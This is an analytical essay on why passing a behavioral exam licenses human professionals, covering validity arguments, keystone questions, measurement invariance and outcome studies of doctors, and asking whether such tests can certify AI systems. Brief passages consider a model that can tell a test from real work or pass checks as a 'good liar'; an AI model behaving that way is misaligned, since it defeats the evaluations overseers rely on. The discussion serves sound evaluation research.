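# Shared human psychology as the unstated premise behind certifying people by their behavior

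## What an examiner infers when a candidate passes

Certification is a decision, based on tests, to let a candidate do a kind of work without anyone checking each act. People who run certification programs use the word more narrowly. In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) describe a license as a government's permission to enter an occupation, and a certificate as a usually voluntary mark of more advanced competence. They add that the line is blurry, since American teachers, for example, need a certificate that works as a license. The difference matters little for what follows from a pass, so "certification" here covers both. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require a license and that about 30% of American workers hold such jobs.

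The decision nearly always rests on a behavioral test, in which examiners observe what a candidate does or answers but do not inspect how the candidate works inside. They then rely on the result in deployment, the real work with its stakes and surprises. Inferring behavior in deployment from behavior under test conditions means extrapolating from a day or two of questions to a career.

When a candidate passes, an examiner infers abilities and conduct that the test did not sample. This seems reasonable partly because examination boards assume that candidates have the motives, limits and failure patterns common to humans, an assumption they have had little cause to write down. How much the success of certification depends on this shared-psychology premise has become a practical question, because candidates are no longer always people. AI systems now take professional exams, and some writers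 propose licensing medical AI much as states license doctors.

### From the examination room to the ward

A candidate doctor in the United States takes licensing exams that last hours or days. Many questions describe a patient and offer a few courses of action, and some tasks are simulations. She will probably do better on the later simulations than on the first. Michael Kane, Brian Clauser and Joanne Kane, in a chapter of Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's *Testing in the Professions* (2017), cite two studies of the US medical licensing exam that found clear improvement over the first several tasks, and they attribute such warm-up effects to growing familiarity with the format. After she also completes supervised training, a state medical board grants her an undifferentiated license, which lets her practice medicine without naming a branch of it. She needs more training and exams to call herself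 a board-certified plastic surgeon, and some specialty boards will keep sending her a few questions every month or two, but once she is licensed nobody checks each thing she does.

The examiners have not seen the candidate at the end of a night shift, or when she is tempted, for example, to alter a chart after an error. They have not seen her bored, either. In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, an article for The Bar Examiner, the measurement theorist Michael Kane explains that test designers concentrate on activities where a mistake has consequences and tend to leave out routine ones such as scheduling and record keeping, which will take up much of her career.

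Exams cover rare emergencies only in part. Designers write questions about them, and Kane quotes with approval the advice to test more heavily on problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed". But choosing the right answer about a collapsing patient is not the same as treating one, and boards do not test candidates where a patient could come to harm. As for the forty years, Kane points out that health, work opportunities and life events change a practitioner's performance in ways nobody can predict.

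Other requirements fill some of these gaps. Supervisors see a trainee when she is tired. A separate character check screens for past felonies and serious lies, though Kane says nobody expects it to predict her conduct accurately.

Boards have tried watching candidates at work. The National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years on a bedside evaluation of medical students with real patients. Kane reports that when two observers rated the same student in two different situations, they agreed no more often than chance. So boards settle for testing the knowledge, skills and judgment that practice requires, and infer from the results how candidates will perform at work.

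### Kane's four inferences

Kane has done more than most to say what that inferring consists of. In his scheme, which *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats at length, anyone who uses a test score is making an argument, and the argument has links that can break separately. Each link takes the examiner from a piece of data to a claim by way of a warrant, a general rule that itself needs support. For a licensing exam there are four:

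1. Scoring goes from what the candidate did to a number. The warrant is the answer key or marking guide. It breaks if a marker slips or the candidate cheats.
2. Generalization goes from the score on these questions, on this day, to the candidate's level across all the questions the board might have set. The warrant is a statistical model. It breaks if the questions were too few or the day was unusual.
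3. Extrapolation goes from that level to the candidate's ability to use the same knowledge, skills and judgment in practice. The warrant is that people who can apply them to test tasks can generally apply them at work, and that people who cannot do the first cannot do the second.
4. Decision goes from the claim about ability to the license itself. The warrant is a rule that everyone at or above the passing score passes, which breaks if experts set that score too low or too high.

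A board can check most of this internally. It can hire a second marker, ask a panel of experts to debate the passing score, or set a second version of the exam and compare results, though Kane, Clauser and Kane complain that boards seldom compare results across occasions. Extrapolation, however, concerns situations where nobody has observed the candidate. Licensing boards can't compare how those who passed and those who failed perform on the job because, as Margolis and colleagues note, the people who failed never get to practice.

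The extrapolation from test performance to competence rests partly on the design of the tasks, which resemble problems from practice. It also rests on a search for anything that would make test performance a misleading guide to competence. If a serious search turns up nothing, Kane, Clauser and Kane write, people are likely to accept the extrapolation.

The premise of shared human psychology lets examiners end that search where they do. They look for confusing wording, an unfamiliar format, leaked questions, or a disability that interferes more with the exam than with the job. These are the ways a human can do better or worse on paper than at work. Nobody looks for a candidate who reasons soundly about a drug dose when the facts are written as an exam question but fails when the same facts are written in a nurse's shorthand. People vary in how well they read shorthand, but a competent doctor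 who has trouble with it will notice and ask. Kane and his co-authors do not name the premise, but they leave room for it by allowing a validator to accept some assumptions without new evidence, and they advise looking for hidden ones.

Generalization also depends a little on the premise of shared human psychology, because statisticians fit their models to human answers and assume measurement invariance. Measurement invariance means that test takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to.

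One could object that a license was never meant to guarantee so much. Kane argues that the exam measures things that are necessary but not sufficient for good practice, so a fail is strong evidence that someone is unready, while a pass guarantees nothing. He explicitly lists conscientiousness among the things a passing candidate might lack. This fairly describes what the score supports, but the public relies on the license for more when it leaves the doctor alone with patients. Schooling, supervised training and the character check only partly justify the step from "has the necessary knowledge" to "needs no one watching", so something else must justify the rest.

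### Motives, limits and failure patterns

An examiner assumes that a passing candidate does not want to harm patients or lose her career, though no exam question establishes either. The character check makes sense only if most candidates feel the same way, because officials look for exceptions and let everyone else through. If indifference to patients were common and left no record, the check would be nearly worthless.

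The examiner also knows that the candidate wants to pass. Clinicians who test memory cannot assume that a patient is trying to do well. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), a low score may reflect the impairment the test is meant to detect, poor concentration that day, refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance, and neuropsychologists use separate indicators to decide whether the score reflects the ability at all. Human scores can therefore be misleading too, but in ways that clinicians know to look for.

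Examiners also rely on limits that all people share. Ernest Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter published by the OECD, describes human working memory as extremely small and long-term memory as limited and unreliable. The candidate cannot have memorized an answer to every case the board might invent, so when she gets an unfamiliar one right, the most likely explanation is that she understood it. Attention and speed are limited too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on the abilities that AI evaluations miss, describes people as monitoring their own work and recovering from errors, at least until they get bored or tired. The examiner has not seen this candidate exhausted, but knows roughly from personal experience how she will decline. She will slow down and skip steps. Because this decline is familiar to everyone, hospitals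 can plan shifts and checklists around it.

A failure pattern is a regular way of going wrong, in which some errors predict others. A candidate who cannot work out a dose from the body weight of a healthy child will also get it wrong for a child with failing kidneys, whose dose needs a further adjustment. The examiner can therefore learn about the harder question by asking the simple one. The same regularity is the basis for the keystone set, a small set of questions that no human who misunderstands the concept would answer all correctly.

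Human errors are less orderly than the example suggests, so this part of the premise needs the most care. Kane's Bar Examiner article reports that performance varies considerably even between similar tasks. A law student may research one issue very well and miss the point of a related one, and better graders do not remove this variation. An error in one skill therefore predicts errors in the skills that build on it, but predicts errors in neighboring topics much less reliably, which is one reason boards have to set so many questions.

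### Why nobody writes the premise down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the example of a hotel guest, who never asks whether the room will have air, to explain why people forget what is universal. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown, who listed more than two hundred characteristics found in every known human culture. Examination boards have likewise never had to test whether a candidate shares human psychology, because practically every candidate has.

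The way exams are made also hides the premise. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, explains that test makers usually write a large bank of questions, try them on a sample of people, and discard any that fail to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. This removes the questions everybody gets right, so the exam tests the things on which humans differ and leaves out what they all share. Davis gives an example from the AI programs of several years ago. Such a program might correctly answer a school science question about the particles in a melting block of iron, but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded. Newer systems have overcome many failures of that period, but an exam board still wouldn't set the watermelon question, because every human candidate would get it right.

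Testing specialists are already strict about changes of population much smaller than the change from humans to AI. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* warns that validity evidence does not "travel" with a test. Evidence that an exam works for medical students finishing a pediatrics placement would not justify using it to license pediatric residents, who are often the same people a few years later. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies the same rule to AI. An AI system does not belong to the population a human test was calibrated on, such as English-speaking adults, so its score lacks the intended meaning until someone validates the test for systems of its kind.

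### Networks, language models and alien cognition

The systems in question are neural networks, computer programs that consist mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. An input such as a sentence is turned into numbers, which pass through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the weights set how strongly each value affects the next. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with a target, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Programmers write the procedure and choose the data, but they can't point to a line of code that makes the network answer a given question as it does.

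A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as an assistant or agent. Between input and output, it forms representations, which are patterns of internal activity that carry information later processing can use, for instance that the patient in the text is a child.

Training rewards right answers, however the network arrives at them. Davis recounts a case from 2018 in which programs had to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Programs did fairly well, and people took this as progress toward grasping the logic of a text. Then researchers found that a program could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the crowd workers who wrote those sentences had habits, such as adding a negation whenever they needed a contradiction. A person with the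 same score would almost certainly have read both sentences. An examiner who assumed the same of the program would have expected it to cope with new pairs from writers without those habits, and it would have failed on them. Those programs were far weaker than current language models, so the case is evidence about training, not about any system now in use.

Alien cognition means producing similar answers through processes whose errors a human would not expect. The term does not imply hostility or low ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use "strange intelligence" for something close to it, a mix of superhuman and subhuman performance that can occur even within a single domain, with real insight alongside mistakes that few humans would make. They think AI is likely to be strange in this sense. *Cognitive Dark Matter* makes the related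 point that AI systems are uneven in how they fail as well as in how often. The kind of failure is the harder problem for an examiner, because when two candidates fail equally rarely, the one who fails in familiar ways is much easier to license than the one who fails in ways nobody thought to look for.

Whether language models differ from people enough to matter is an empirical question. They may not, since they learn from human writing and may well have picked up human ways of reasoning along with the words. But learning from human writing also makes the evidence hard to interpret. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* observes that a model's training text includes the tests themselves and descriptions of how people answer them. A model that makes a typically human mistake may share the process behind it, or may only have learned from text what the mistake looks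 like.

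## Why a short test can be enough for people

An examiner who knows which mistakes occur together can test a keystone set of questions and skip the rest of the topic, even if she doesn't know what process produces those mistakes. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a small formal framework, which makes the part of the shared-psychology premise about failure patterns precise enough to argue about.

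### Keystone questions

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that make a poem a haiku. An interpretation is a function that labels every piece of text bearing on the concept, including possible definitions and examples, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation is correct. H is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and every member of H except the correct one is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

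Nobody can check a student's interpretation of a concept against every possible text. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because H, the set of ways people might interpret the concept, is small and people's mistakes follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one haiku is enough to reveal it. A keystone set is a minimal set of texts such that any interpretation in H that labels all of them correctly is the correct interpretation.

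M is the set of interpretations that language models might hold. A human test is valid for models if M and H are the same set. First, a model that answers the keystone questions correctly has an interpretation in M, and therefore in H. Second, only the correct interpretation in H gets all of those questions right, so the model has understood the concept. If M contains interpretations that no human holds, the first step fails, and a model may answer every keystone question correctly but be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call these errors potemkins, after the fake villages.

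The proof doesn't require M to equal H. It only requires M to lie inside H, meaning that models misunderstand only in ways that people do. A particular exam can still be valid for models with misunderstandings that no human has, as long as each of those misunderstandings produces an error somewhere on that exam. So evidence that networks think differently from people does not by itself discredit a test. A model that passes the test and then fails on the same concept would be damaging evidence, and Mancoridis and colleagues report such failures in every model they examined.

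AI researchers routinely infer understanding from scores, usually without comment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the results were the capabilities. They used to be more careful. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, nobody credits a program that classifies X-rays well with understanding vision. People expect it only to do well on similar X-rays.

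### A toy exam on prime numbers

Suppose the whole subject consists of ten yes-or-no questions about whether each number from 1 to 10 is prime. The correct answer is yes for 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose also that people misunderstand what a prime is in only three ways, and that teachers know all three.

| What the candidate takes a prime to be | Answers yes to | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any odd number | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 9 |
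| Any number that only 1 and itself divide, counting 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| 2, and every odd number after it | 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 9 |

The examiner needs to ask only about 1 and 9, though neither question is enough alone. Everyone with one of the three misreadings gets at least one of them wrong, so a candidate who gets both right will also get the other eight right.

Next, suppose the candidate might have any pattern of errors. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of answers. After two right answers, 256 patterns are still possible, and 255 of them contain at least one error. Each further right answer halves the number of possible patterns, but the examiner doesn't know that the candidate has the concept until he has answered all ten correctly. She can't extrapolate, because the answers she has heard carry no information about the ones she hasn't.

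In an intermediate case, the candidate makes at most one mistake, which could be on any of the ten questions. That leaves only eleven possible patterns and rules out almost 99% of the original 1,024. The examiner still has to ask all ten questions to be sure there is no mistake, because it could be on the one she skipped. She knows that at most one answer is wrong, but that answer could be a serious one, such as a doctor's answer about a fatal drug combination.

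Learning theorists study the same problem from the teacher's side. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021), following Goldman and Kearns, defines a teaching set as a set of labelled examples that fits only one concept in a given family. A keystone set is a smallest-possible teaching set for the correct interpretation within the human family, except that the examiner asks for the labels instead of supplying them. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) uses a family built like the one-mistake case as an example. It also mentions an infinite family, very simple by a standard measure of complexity, in which no concept has a finite teaching set, so no finite exam could identify the correct concept in that family.

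### Networks do not err at random

The case with 255 wrong patterns describes trained networks poorly. Training builds habits into a network, and one habit produces many related errors. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives an example from questions in the style of certification exams for Scrum, a way of organizing software projects. In four questions that the study examined closely, the wrong answers "were not random", and on one of them every model chose the same wrong option. The models tended to overgeneralize from associated words, underweight modal verbs, and struggle with options that combined several claims. The study attributes some of the errors to badly worded questions.

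Four selected questions are weak evidence about networks in general. But the result is consistent with the 2018 programs that judged sentence pairs by looking for a negation, where a single shortcut also had many consequences. Networks can probably misunderstand in more ways than the three human misreadings, but not in every possible way.

An examiner benefits from this order only if she knows the habits. A few sentence pairs in which the negation pointed to the wrong answer would have exposed the 2018 programs, but someone had to think of writing them first. Teachers know how children misread "prime" because they have marked a lot of homework and once misread it themselves. Someone has to discover a network's habits by testing, and may have to start again when developers train the next model differently. A short exam for networks is therefore possible, but developing it would take a long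 investigation.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the keystone assumption obviously wrong even for people, because students memorize definitions and typical problems and pass exams without much understanding. This seems right about many real exams, so H must include the interpretations of students who cram. A definition alone is therefore a bad keystone, and the examiner also needs some unfamiliar problems. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. They simulated longer keystone sets, with a definition plus several correct applications, and found that models that passed them were only modestly more reliable on further questions.

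Another, less obvious gap in the framework is that it treats an interpretation as fixed, and so assumes that a candidate who has the concept always applies it correctly. Keystone questions test only whether a doctor understands dosing, and a doctor who does may still misplace a decimal point at four in the morning.

### Measurement invariance

Examination boards mostly don't think of competence as something a candidate either has or lacks. They treat it as a quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly, and this gives the premise a statistical form that researchers can check. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the test score, ξ the candidate's true level of the trait, and g a group that the candidate might belong to. The test has measurement invariance for that group if, for every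 level y,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the probability distribution of scores. In other words, if you already know how competent someone is, learning which group she belongs to does not change your prediction of her score.

Since nobody can observe ξ directly, statisticians fit a model of how it produces the answers. The simplest version, for question i, is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

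Here α_i is the expected score on the question for someone whose trait level is zero, and ε_i is noise. The factor loading λ_i is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. It equals the covariance of the answer with the trait, divided by the variance of the trait.

Groups can differ on each of these numbers. If one group has seen a leaked question, its α for that question goes up, and its members score better than equally competent people who haven't seen it. If λ is close to zero in some group, the question hardly measures anything there. The paper's example is a personality item, "finds clever ways to do things", meant to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people its loading was 0.60, which on a standardized scale means that open-mindedness explains 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In the paper's run with GPT-4, it explained about 6%.

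Researchers test for invariance by estimating the model separately for each group and checking whether its parameters differ by more than chance would explain. A weaker property, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. The question then tracks the trait equally well in both groups, but one group could still need more competence than the other to reach the same passing score.

Similar average scores are weak evidence that people answered a questionnaire in similar ways. Personality questionnaires contain reversed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. If half the items are reversed, someone who ticks "agree a little" for every item without reading scores 4 out of 5 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this person would look normal.

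For human groups, a board can check part of the premise in its own data by testing for measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same competence in each group. This is harder with models because the method needs a sample from a population, and it is unclear what that population would be. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* notes that researchers have not agreed whether a single model counts as an individual or as a whole population of possible answers. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them descend from a few originals and so are not independent of one another. Even if someone solved this problem, invariance would only establish that the same score means the same competence at the time of the test. A board would still have to show separately that test results extrapolate to the ward.

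### What a pass reveals about motives

Loadings and keystone questions both concern what a candidate can do. A small calculation with invented numbers is more useful for showing what we can infer from a pass about what she will choose to do.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a medical license and 20 of them (2%) are bad, meaning they would harm patients if they stood to gain from it. All 980 good candidates pass. If 10% of the bad candidates also pass, the risk that a licensed doctor is bad falls to 2 in 982, or about 0.2%. If all the bad candidates pass, the risk is still 2%. In general, when every good candidate passes, passing multiplies the odds that a candidate is bad by the share of bad candidates who pass.

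A written exam on its own probably screens out almost no dishonest candidates, since they want the license as much as honest ones do and can work out which answers the board would like to see. If only 10% of them pass, that is likely because of the years of supervised training and the character check, since people who don't care about patients find it hard to hide this from colleagues for that long. Much of the reassurance also comes from the fact that only 2% of candidates in this example are dishonest, so a board whose screening for motives was worthless would still license 98 good doctors out of every 100.

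Licensing boards have a rough idea of what share of human candidates would do harm and what share of those would pass the test, if only from what earlier license holders went on to do. For an unfamiliar kind of mind, both numbers are unknown. If half of all such candidates would do harm and 10% of those pass, then about 9% of the successful candidates are harmful. If all the harmful candidates pass, half of the successful ones are harmful. The true share of harmful candidates might also be far below 2%, as a developer who has trained a model to be helpful would presumably hope. A pass looks the same to the examiner in each case, so she has to get the two numbers from something other than the test.

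### Why people are so alike

The argument so far has assumed that human minds vary within a narrow range. Genetics offers one reason to believe this. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) set out to explain how people can share one human nature when each person has a unique combination of genes.

Their argument starts from the complexity of mental abilities. Seeing an object or dealing with a threat takes machinery with many interdependent parts, and building it takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes. If people carried different sets of genes for fundamentally different mental machinery, their children would inherit fragments of each set, and neither kind would work. Sexual reproduction therefore breaks up any complex design that depends on genes only some people carry, so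 the designs that last are those whose genes practically everybody has.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives a numerical example. If a mechanism needs six genes, and each is independently present in 10% of the population, only one person in a million has all six. Selection can hardly favor a mechanism so rarely assembled. Yudkowsky adds that selection does little to favor a gene that depends on another until the other gene is nearly universal. This is a bit too strong, because, as one commenter on the essay replied, the dependent gene can spread when only 20% of the population has the other one, with a fifth of the advantage it would have if everyone did, so long as it does no harm to the rest.

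Genes can still change how strongly a mechanism operates without breaking it. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share the same basic design. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that aggression works similarly, with one shared mechanism and an inherited threshold that makes some people easier to provoke. On this view, most inherited differences between people are differences of degree, which exams are good at measuring.

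Tooby and Cosmides allow for exceptions. A single gene can switch between two complete designs, as happens with biological sex, though everyone carries the genes for both. A trait can also persist because it is an advantage when rare, like being aggressive where most others back down. And mutations sometimes break a mechanism. Some of these differences may go unnoticed for a long time. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay mentions estimates that about 2% of people may be unable to recognize faces, and suggests that nobody had noticed because people with the condition learn to work around it and don't talk about it. Those habits would also have hidden it from an examiner.

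People disagree about how far this psychological unity goes. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a later LessWrong post, draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who argue that small adaptations can spread quickly through a population and have powerful effects. But even they accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, and the examiner's inference depends mostly on complex adaptations. A better reason for caution is that the argument for a shared design is based on how genes behave. It makes a shared design likely but doesn't measure how much two candidates for the same license differ.

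A shared human nature doesn't make people trustworthy, because it contains bad motives as well as good ones. The mechanisms Tooby and Cosmides discuss include aggression and sexual jealousy. The genetic argument therefore gives no particular reason to expect that only 2% of candidates are bad. It does help to explain why a supervisor can often recognize the bad ones, who are greedy, careless or cruel in ways that other people understand from their own experience.

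Examiners also use their own minds as a model to predict behavior that no exam covers. To guess what a young doctor will do after a mistake that nobody saw, an examiner can imagine having made it herself. She feels some of the embarrassment and the temptation to keep quiet, and can make a fair guess at whether a decent person would give in. This method is quick and works for situations that nobody listed in advance, but it depends on the examiner's mind and the doctor's working alike.

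Unfortunately, this way of predicting behavior produces an answer just as readily when the minds are not alike. Yudkowsky complains about films in which a machine stays calm until the stress gets too much, then gets angry and makes an angry human face. An examiner would be doing the same thing if she assumed that a model would be more careful for the rest of the day after making an embarrassing error.

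The genetic argument does not justify her doing that. When a commenter asked whether the principle also applied to ideas, Yudkowsky answered that it does not hold for ideas or artifacts, because designers can change many parts at once. Networks have no parents whose genes must fit together. Any resemblance they have to people comes from training, and somebody has to check how far it extends.

### Testing without the premise

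An examiner who wants to assume nothing about the candidate's psychology can use statistics instead. She draws cases at random from the work itself, keeps them out of the candidate's training, and counts the failures. Mancoridis and colleagues give an example: if a model scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions, one should expect it to score about 95% on another sample from the same source. Because this reasoning depends on how she drew the cases, it works equally well for a person, a neural network or a coin.

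Random testing requires a large number of cases. If a candidate handles 300 random cases without a failure, the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. With keystone questions, she needs far fewer cases because she can rely on what teachers already know about human error.

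A random sample also represents only the population it was drawn from. A hospital can sample last year's patients but not next year's, who may have a new disease or be taking a new drug. Even trying to sample from the same source again can go wrong. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* describes work by Recht and colleagues, who recreated the test sets of two well-known image collections. The ranking of the programs stayed much the same, but individual programs' accuracy differed a great deal between the old and new sets. And if a candidate can tell a test from real work, the test differs from the work in some way, however carefully the examiner chooses the cases.

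Testing a model on a large number of cases is practical. A model can take a test, return to exactly the state it was in before, and take another without remembering the first or getting tired. Developers can run many copies at once, so an exam of 300,000 cases is realistic for a model, though not for a doctor. They can also present one case in twenty wordings, including the nurse's shorthand, and see whether the answer changes. If they then leave the weights unchanged, the system in use is the same one that took the exam, whereas a doctor twenty years into her career has changed since she took hers.

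Repeating a test mostly reveals how much a model's answers vary by chance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* reports that when GPT-4 took a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, it answered 18 of the items the same way every time. The last 99 runs added almost nothing on those items, and no number of runs could have revealed anything about questions that weren't on the questionnaire.

Retesting for bad motives has a similar limit. If bad candidates passed each test 10% of the time, independently, a second pass would cut the risk in the earlier example from 0.2% to 0.02%. But if the 10% who pass are the good liars, they will pass again and the risk will stay at 0.2%. Resetting a model between attempts stops it from learning over repeated tests what the examiners are looking for, but it doesn't help if the model could already tell.

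Copying also means that all the copies share the same small risk. If each of 1,000 licensed doctors has a 0.2% chance of being bad, about two will be bad, probably in different hospitals and among colleagues who might notice. If a hospital system instead fills 1,000 posts with copies of one model that carries the same 0.2% risk, most likely none of them is bad, but there is a 0.2% chance that they all are. In that case, their colleagues would be copies with the same fault.

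## Follow-up studies of people who were tested and licensed

Even when a candidate is human, a pass is worth relying on only if people who score well go on to work well. Researchers can check this because hospitals record who was in charge of each patient, licensing authorities keep files on complaints, and examination boards keep old scores. Studies that match these records usually find that people with better scores do better work. But the link is weak, so much of licensed people's good record needs another explanation.

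### Exam scores and patient deaths

In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), John Norcini and co-authors examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. All the doctors had trained abroad and had taken the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for doctor and hospital differences, the researchers found that each standard deviation increase in exam score (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower risk that a patient would die in the hospital.

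Norcini later worked on a second study, which covered five common conditions and used scores from all three parts of the exam. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed its data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, using a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Among 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors, each additional standard deviation in exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this comes to one or two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

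The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog commentary, complains that people discussed the second Norcini study uncritically, and notes that researchers from the National Board of Medical Examiners wrote it. The board helps run the exam, so it has a stake in the result. Its researchers also conducted the reanalysis.

Doctors with high scores may also get jobs at better hospitals, so Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared doctors within the same hospital. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the board certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the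 bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The averages of the top and bottom quarters of a bell curve are about two and a half standard deviations apart, so the effect is roughly 3% per standard deviation, a little less than in Pennsylvania.

Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that residency programs give doctors at the end of their training. Doctors with high ratings did no better on any outcome than doctors with low ones. This is surprising, because supervisors watch trainees for years, while the exam lasts about a day. Perhaps supervisors know more than they are willing to include in their ratings.

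### Complaints and discipline

Death rates mostly reflect skill, so researchers studying conduct have turned to complaints. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, followed 3,424 doctors who took a Canadian exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. In the exam, candidates work through 20 cases with people trained to play patients. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against these doctors.

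Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for doctors in the top quarter. The score predicted complaints well for one based on three or four short encounters. But Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that the bottom quarter's poor communication accounted for only 10% of the upheld complaints.

In the same exam, the scores for examining the patient and for solving the case predicted nothing. The best predictor was a section of the written exam on clinical decisions. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on it had 77% more upheld complaints about the quality of their care. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the section predicted complaints well because its questions cover only the steps in a case where doctors are likely to make mistakes that harm patients. If so, its success depended on the people who wrote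 it already knowing how doctors go wrong, which is the part of the shared-psychology premise that concerns failure patterns.

The best evidence on the most serious misconduct comes from student files. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 graduates of three American medical schools who had been disciplined by state boards to 469 graduates of the same schools and years who had not. Without knowing which graduates had been disciplined, researchers searched the student files for signs of unprofessional behavior, such as missing clinics or arguing with criticism. They found such signs in 39.1% of the disciplined doctors' files and 19.2% of the others. After adjustment, graduates with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline.

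Test scores predicted discipline much less well than behavior did. Papadakis and colleagues attribute 26% of the disciplinary cases to unprofessional behavior in medical school and 1% to low scores on the admission test. Scores on the first part of the licensing exam were missing for many of the doctors and would not have predicted discipline in the final analysis. But the evidence on exams is mixed, because *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found that British doctors who did badly in postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions later.

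Even the student files would be a poor basis for turning people away. Boards disciplined about 0.3% of practicing American doctors at the time. Given how common bad records were in each group, the rate among doctors with a bad record would be about 0.6%. A school that expelled every student with such a record would lose about a fifth of its class, and nearly all of those students would never have been disciplined as doctors.

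### What a validity coefficient of 0.4 means

Psychologists who study hiring have asked the same question about a much wider range of jobs. They report a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's test results and a measure of their job performance. It is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of this research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that selection methods are useful but predict considerably less than psychologists had thought. The best method, structured interviews in which every applicant gets the same questions, has a coefficient of about 0.4.

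If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average will, on average, perform 0.4 standard deviations above average at work. The test accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in performance. About 63% of applicants who score above average will also be above average at the job, compared with 50% of applicants picked by coin toss.

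An examiner cares more about the very worst performers. If a test with a coefficient of 0.4 fails the bottom 10% of candidates, it will stop about 41% of the people who would have been in the worst 1% at the job. The other 59% pass, so the share of such people falls from 1% before the exam to about 0.66% after it. This reduction is well worth having, particularly in medicine, but a profession that relied on this exam alone would still have about two thirds of its original share of very poor performers.

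Many tests have correlations below 0.4. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance before any statistical correction. At that level, 55% of people with above-average scores would be above average at work.

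### The candidates who never practice

These figures probably understate what exams do, because the people who failed are missing from the data. Most of an exam's value may come from keeping out people who would have been terrible, and their performance is never observed. Scores also vary less among those who pass, which shrinks their correlation with anything else. If the true correlation is 0.4 and a fifth of candidates fail, researchers who follow the rest will find a correlation of about 0.32, or about 0.25 if half fail.

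Researchers can correct for this when they know how widely scores varied among all applicants. They often don't know, and the 2022 review lowered the accepted estimates largely because earlier reviews had applied the correction where it wasn't justified. Some critics think the new estimates correct too little.

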